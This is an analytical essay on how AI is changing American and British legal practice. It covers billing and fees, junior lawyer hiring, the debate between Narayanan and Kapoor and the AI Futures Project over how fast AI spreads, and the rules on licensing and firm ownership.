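So far, AI has changed lawyers' work much as earlier tools did. Existing firms have bought it, most of them still bill by the hour, and the lawyer who signs a document is still responsible for it. Large firms' rates, hours and profits rose in the first half of 2026. A bigger change is still possible, because AI keeps improving and people can use it without a lawyer.

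Firms generally adopted the older tools without changing who owned the firm or who was responsible for the work. Routine tasks tended to move between staff, as typing moved from secretaries to lawyers, and clients got faster answers, but there is little sign that they paid less. Most lawyers never used the software described in the 2011 New York Times headline "Armies of Expensive Lawyers, Replaced by Cheaper Software", which Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) recall in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*. The headline ran the year before a court first approved predictive coding.

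### Fees and hours

At the firms in Thomson Reuters' *Law Firm Financial Index Q1 2026* (2026), hourly rates were 7.0% higher than a year earlier. Total billable hours rose 2.7% while hours per lawyer fell 0.4%, so the firms must have had about 3% more lawyers. By the second quarter, demand was on course for its strongest year since 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Q2 2026 LFFI* (2026). Associates (salaried lawyers below the rank of partner) and partners who own no share of the firm did most of the extra work. Profit per head grew faster than revenue.

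Wells Fargo's survey of the 200 highest-earning firms found similar results. *Biglaw Is Riding The AI Boom To A Record First Half* (Rubino, 2026) reports that their revenue rose by 12.4% and their net income by 17.5% in the first half of 2026. Wells Fargo attributes much of the activity to spending on AI, such as data centre deals, which need lawyers whether or not those lawyers use AI.

This boom makes it hard to tell whether AI is reducing the hours each matter takes, because a firm that finishes sooner can fill the time with new work. Firms also waited 8.5 days longer to be paid than a year earlier. The rates they collected rose by 7.3%, compared with 9% in the first half of 2025. Rubino attributes most of that slowdown to unbilled or unpaid work and only a little to discounts.

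Clio's *2026 Legal Trends Report* (2026) found that the average lawyer among Clio's customers recorded 28% of the working day as billable in 2016 and 39% in 2025. It projects 42% for 2026, which would add about 14 billable minutes to an eight-hour day. This trend is the opposite of what people expect from a tool that saves lawyers' time, but much of the rise may have nothing to do with AI, and Clio sells AI products.

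Law firms can save time without lowering bills because clients already don't pay for all the time lawyers record. According to LawNext (2026), an annual report on the American legal market found that firms collect only 85.6% of the value of associates' work. If an associate records 1,000 hours and the firm collects the equivalent of 856, AI could eliminate the other 144 without changing the client's bill. The report recommends roughly this, saying that firms can automate unpaid work without affecting revenue. It also warned that demand might shrink in the middle of 2026, which did not happen.

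Saving time costs a firm money if it bills by the hour and can't fill the saved hours with other work. Above the Law calculates that a lawyer who charges $300 an hour and loses six to ten billable hours a week would earn $86,000 to $144,000 less a year. Most AI users in 8am's survey saved less than six hours a week, but losing even the average of about three and a half would cost that lawyer about $50,000 a year. In the same survey, 25% of lawyers expected AI to reduce the hours billed per matter, and 22% expected a broader move to flat fees and similar arrangements.

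Law360 Canada's *Small Law AI Use Isn't Translating Into Revenue, Report Says* describes a Clio survey in which AI had not led 86% of solo practitioners and 78% of small firms to change their pricing. More than half of the large firms had made some changes because of AI, though a pricing change may well be an increase. Large firms usually still bill by the hour, as the title of LawFuel's *BigLaw Spent a Fortune on AI. It Still Bills by the Hour* (2026) indicates.

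Hourly billing is less dominant in Britain and Ireland, where fixed fees cover 53% of matters and hourly billing 32%, according to Legal Futures' *Inside the UK & Ireland Legal Insights Report 2026* (2026). The article credits AI with part of the shift to fixed fees, but British solicitors were charging them for routine work such as house sales long before ChatGPT. Under a fixed fee, the firm keeps the gain from any time it saves until a competitor offers a lower price.

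### Junior lawyers

AI should affect junior lawyers early, since they do much of the reading and drafting that AI does best. Gray and Taylor (2026) report in *Jobs & JDs Employment for the Class of 2025* that firms with more than 500 lawyers hired about 540 fewer new graduates than the year before, a fall of 7.5% and the first since 2014. They ask whether generative AI is partly responsible. Leipold is more definite in *The Job Market for New Law Grads*, and blames uncertainty about how AI will affect law firms' business.

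AI is unlikely to be the main cause, given the timing. Large American firms recruit students about two years before they graduate, employ them for a summer, and then offer permanent jobs to nearly all of them (97% in 2025). They would have chosen most of the class of 2025 in 2023, when few lawyers used AI and firms had just had several years of unusually heavy hiring. The whole graduating class also shrank by 7.0%, and a record 84.6% of graduates found jobs that require a law licence.

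Later recruiting figures don't show a growing effect either. According to NALP's *Law Student Recruiting Moves Earlier as Employer-Sponsored Hiring Expands, New Report Finds* (2026), the average summer class per office fell from ten students in 2023 to nine in 2024 and eight in 2025. But in the 2025 recruiting season, when lawyers' use of AI was rising fastest, total offers for the following summer rose 0.4%. Students accepted 52% of them, up from 49%, which implies about 6% more acceptances. The median office made four offers, a record low, so recruiting was probably becoming more concentrated in big offices.

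Artificial Lawyer's *New Associate Hiring is Flat* (2026) reports another count, from the software company SurePoint, in which the 200 highest-earning law firms hired only slightly fewer new graduates in 2025 (7,426) than in 2022 (7,489). Those firms grew a great deal over the period, so new graduates make up a smaller share of their lawyers. That could be an early effect of AI, or firms may simply prefer experienced lawyers.

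Most firms plan to favour experienced associates over new graduates through 2027, according to a Citigroup and Hildebrandt report cited by Above the Law. FindLaw reports that 141 American and Canadian firms hired 3,296 associates from other firms in 2025 and 3,039 straight from law school. Without figures for earlier years, this doesn't show that the balance has changed. Favouring experienced associates also has a limit, because somebody has to train them first. At least one large firm is still investing in its juniors. LawFuel's *Ropes & Gray Gives Juniors 400 Hours to Learn AI* (2026) describes the Boston-based firm's programme.

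### AI as a normal technology

The best-known argument that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy over decades. They distinguish between invention (new methods, such as large language models), innovation (products built with those methods) and diffusion (the spread of those products through society). A breakthrough can quickly speed up invention, but people and organizations still have to change how they work. Factories took nearly 40 years to benefit much from electric power, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it.

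Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier examined about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They also describe a hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. The program took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had recognized.

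Skeptics also give little weight to exam results. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at recalling. Preparing a court filing also takes judgement about strategy, which can't be graded against a set of correct answers. The tasks that would change the profession most if AI could do them are therefore the hardest to test.

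This argument allows for AI becoming much more capable, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect. They predict that more and more human work will consist of directing and checking AI systems. A law firm could then work very differently and still have lawyers in charge.

### Three bottlenecks in law

Curl and colleagues, who include Narayanan and Kapoor, apply this view to legal costs, arguing that cheaper legal work will not automatically give clients cheaper results. A client pays for a settlement or a safe contract, and the number of pages the lawyers produce matters only if it helps achieve that.

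One bottleneck on AI's effect on legal work is regulation, mainly the bans on unlicensed practice and on outside ownership of law firms. Another is competition between opposing lawyers. If both sides in a lawsuit can write motions at half the price, each may write twice as many, and neither gains. A party that can impose high costs on its opponent also tends to get a better settlement, which gives both sides a reason to produce more. Discovery may be an example of this, though the evidence that digital documents raised its cost is thin.

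Between 1996 and 2016, the average merger or acquisition agreement grew from 35 to 88 single-spaced pages, and its language became harder to read. Word processors had made long contracts easy to produce, but they were already standard in 1996, so they can't fully explain the growth. John Coates, the legal scholar who measured it, argues that the extra pages dealt with real new risks. If he is right, clients benefited from the longer contracts, though the contracts didn't get cheaper.

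The remaining bottleneck is human attention. A judge has to read what the parties file, and a client should understand a contract before signing it. Curl and colleagues cite an estimate by the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. Arbel also calculated that spending the country's entire civil legal aid budget of $2.7 billion on the federal courts would raise their capacity by 30% at most.

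A hypothetical lawsuit shows how these limits combine. Suppose the case takes a lawyer 100 hours, and AI takes over tasks that filled 60 of them but adds 10 hours of checking, so the lawyer now needs 50. If the other side uses AI to file twice as much, and this doubles all the lawyer's work, the total returns to 100 hours. If the other side files no more than before and AI becomes reliable enough to need no checking, the lawyer still spends 40 hours talking to the client, negotiating and appearing in court.

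Curl and colleagues allow several exceptions. Wills and other estate planning usually involve no opponent, so a faster lawyer or a good program can make them cheaper, as LegalZoom did. Contract negotiations are less of a contest than lawsuits, since both sides want a deal. Court limits on the length of filings also limit the arms race. And in small firms, where lawyers spend most of the day on unbilled work, AI could lower costs by handling appointments and invoices. The rise in billable time among Clio's customers fits this last possibility, but so far it has meant more billing, with no evidence of lower prices.

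### The case for a larger change

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that expects AI to advance much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor do. Its reply to them, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that the cautious hospitals and courts in their essay are a poor guide to how fast AI will spread. A hospital that wanted a sepsis program had to hold meetings, pay the developer, connect the software to its records and train its staff, but a doctor who wants advice from ChatGPT only has to type a question. The speed of adoption therefore depends on the boldest users, and many professionals have started using AI without waiting for their institutions.

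The AI Futures Project cited figures that overstated how many doctors and lawyers were using AI. In one study it cited, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and in another, lawyers' use of AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. But the American Bar Association found that only 30% of lawyers were using AI in 2024, and the American Medical Association put doctors' use of any kind of AI that year at 66%, even counting those who were unsure. The project correctly predicted that use would keep rising, and by 2026 the main surveys of both professions showed use at roughly the levels it had claimed.

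The paper's explanation of why AI spreads so easily is less of a challenge to the old pattern. According to the paper, AI fits into existing work "the same way a lawyer might consult a paralegal". A lawyer who consults a paralegal still decides what to do, signs the result and sends the bill. AI could spread very fast in this role without changing the profession's structure much.

The more serious challenge is that AI keeps improving while people adopt it. Earlier tools improved too, as research databases added more law and computers became cheaper and easier to use, but the lawyer's part in the work hardly changed. Computers could not decide what a contract should say in 1980, and they still could not in 1995. By late 2026, AI agents often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A comparable legal system could review all the contracts in a company sale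 or prepare a complete court filing, leaving the lawyer only to set the task and approve the result.

Programming may be too favorable a comparison, because a developer can run a program to see whether it works, while a mistake in a will may stay hidden for decades. Curl and colleagues also wrote in February 2026 that better models had not yet made legal products more reliable, because firms need time to adapt. Damien Charlotin reports a fall in invented citations, which suggests some improvement since then, though later revisions could erase that fall.

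AI Futures expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and to become capable enough to overcome most of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. If that happens, past office technologies will be a poor guide to how fast AI spreads. Its spread would still depend partly on whether the law let it give advice, though AI Futures thinks it could help change those rules too.

### Does use mean dependence?

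Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to measure AI use in hours, because a lawyer can use AI every day and barely need it. They point out that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it was involved in only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. AI Futures replies that time is a poor measure of importance, since people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon. This is a reasonable objection, because a lawyer who spends five minutes asking AI for the weaknesses in a brief may change the outcome of the case.

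Revenue is another possible measure. In Clio's 2026 report, 64% of people at firms that use AI said it had helped revenue, up from 36% a year earlier. Firms using Clio's own AI earned 8.1% more per lawyer than similar firms without it, though successful firms may be more likely to buy new software. Fewer than a third of solo and small firms had increased their revenue with AI, compared with nearly 60% of the largest firms, according to Clio's *Small Law Firms Lag Larger Peers on Using AI to Grow Revenue*.

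Some lawyers don't depend on AI yet. In the interviews for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice*, 59% of public defenders had never used it professionally. One had only the free legal database that came with bar membership, and others faced office policies or court orders that kept case material out of AI systems. Nine of the defenders, more than half, found AI's output unhelpful or unreliable. The study is small and dates from 2025, but it covers criminal defence, where a mistake can send someone to prison. Its results fit the prediction that AI spreads slowly in such work.

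Better evidence of dependence would be a firm that could no longer do its work on time without AI, or had stopped employing people to do that work. The hiring figures so far show neither, and the average mid-sized firm has increased its headcount by more than 8% since January 2023, according to LawNext.

### Can clients go round the lawyer?

Companies can use AI to do more legal work themselves. According to The Professions Cloud's *Clients Are Doing the AI Math* (2026), Everlaw, which sells litigation software, reported in October 2026 that in-house legal departments were using AI to cut their spending on outside firms. LawFuel reports that AT&T is reducing the number of firms it hires. DuPont made a similar cut in the 1990s, so neither change is entirely new. Work that moves in-house also stays with licensed lawyers. Outside firms' hours were still rising in the first half of 2026, and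 they would probably be falling if many companies were moving a lot of work in-house.

People can ask AI legal questions without involving a lawyer. In Clio's survey, 24% of American adults had already done so, and another 40% would consider it. That is far more people than ever used LegalZoom, though the figure counts someone who asked one question about a parking ticket the same as someone who had AI draft a will. The survey also found that 46% would consult AI before contacting a lawyer, but this doesn't show how many would then hire one. Many of these people would never have paid a lawyer, so AI can change how the public gets legal help without taking much income from the profession.

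Courts may also give people AI tools directly. *In With the Old* (2026) proposes adding AI to the guided online forms that people without lawyers use to prepare court papers, to help them describe what happened in their own words. The paper predicts that some lawyers will attack this as unauthorized practice, or even as coaching a witness.

### Will the licence boundary move?

State supreme courts, more than legislatures, decide who may practise law in the United States, although legislatures can step in, as Texas's did in 1999. Curl and colleagues report that seven states have created a new class of provider, licensed to do limited legal work without being a lawyer, and that ten more are considering it. They cite the economist David Autor, who compares these providers to nurse practitioners, a role that nurses and doctors created in the 1960s to take on some of doctors' work. With AI to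 help them, these providers might handle cases that now need a lawyer, and a licensed person would still be answerable.

States have both loosened and tightened their rules on who can own law firms. In Arizona, which lets non-lawyers own them, the number of authorized businesses grew from 19 in 2022 to 136 in 2025. In Utah, it fell from 39 to 11 over the same period, after the state's supreme court tightened its requirements. Lawyers and business groups had asked the courts in both states for limits, even though Utah's regulator had received only 20 complaints in total.

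AI services have benefited less than these numbers might suggest. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) reports that Utah has approved no service it classes as "high innovation", and that the few AI services in its programme typically involve lawyers. The paper argues that requiring a person to review the output removes much of the saving and makes the service too expensive for those who need it most. Utah has been bolder in medicine, where state officials agreed, without consulting the medical board, to let AI renew prescriptions. In law, the decision belongs to a court that has recently become more cautious.
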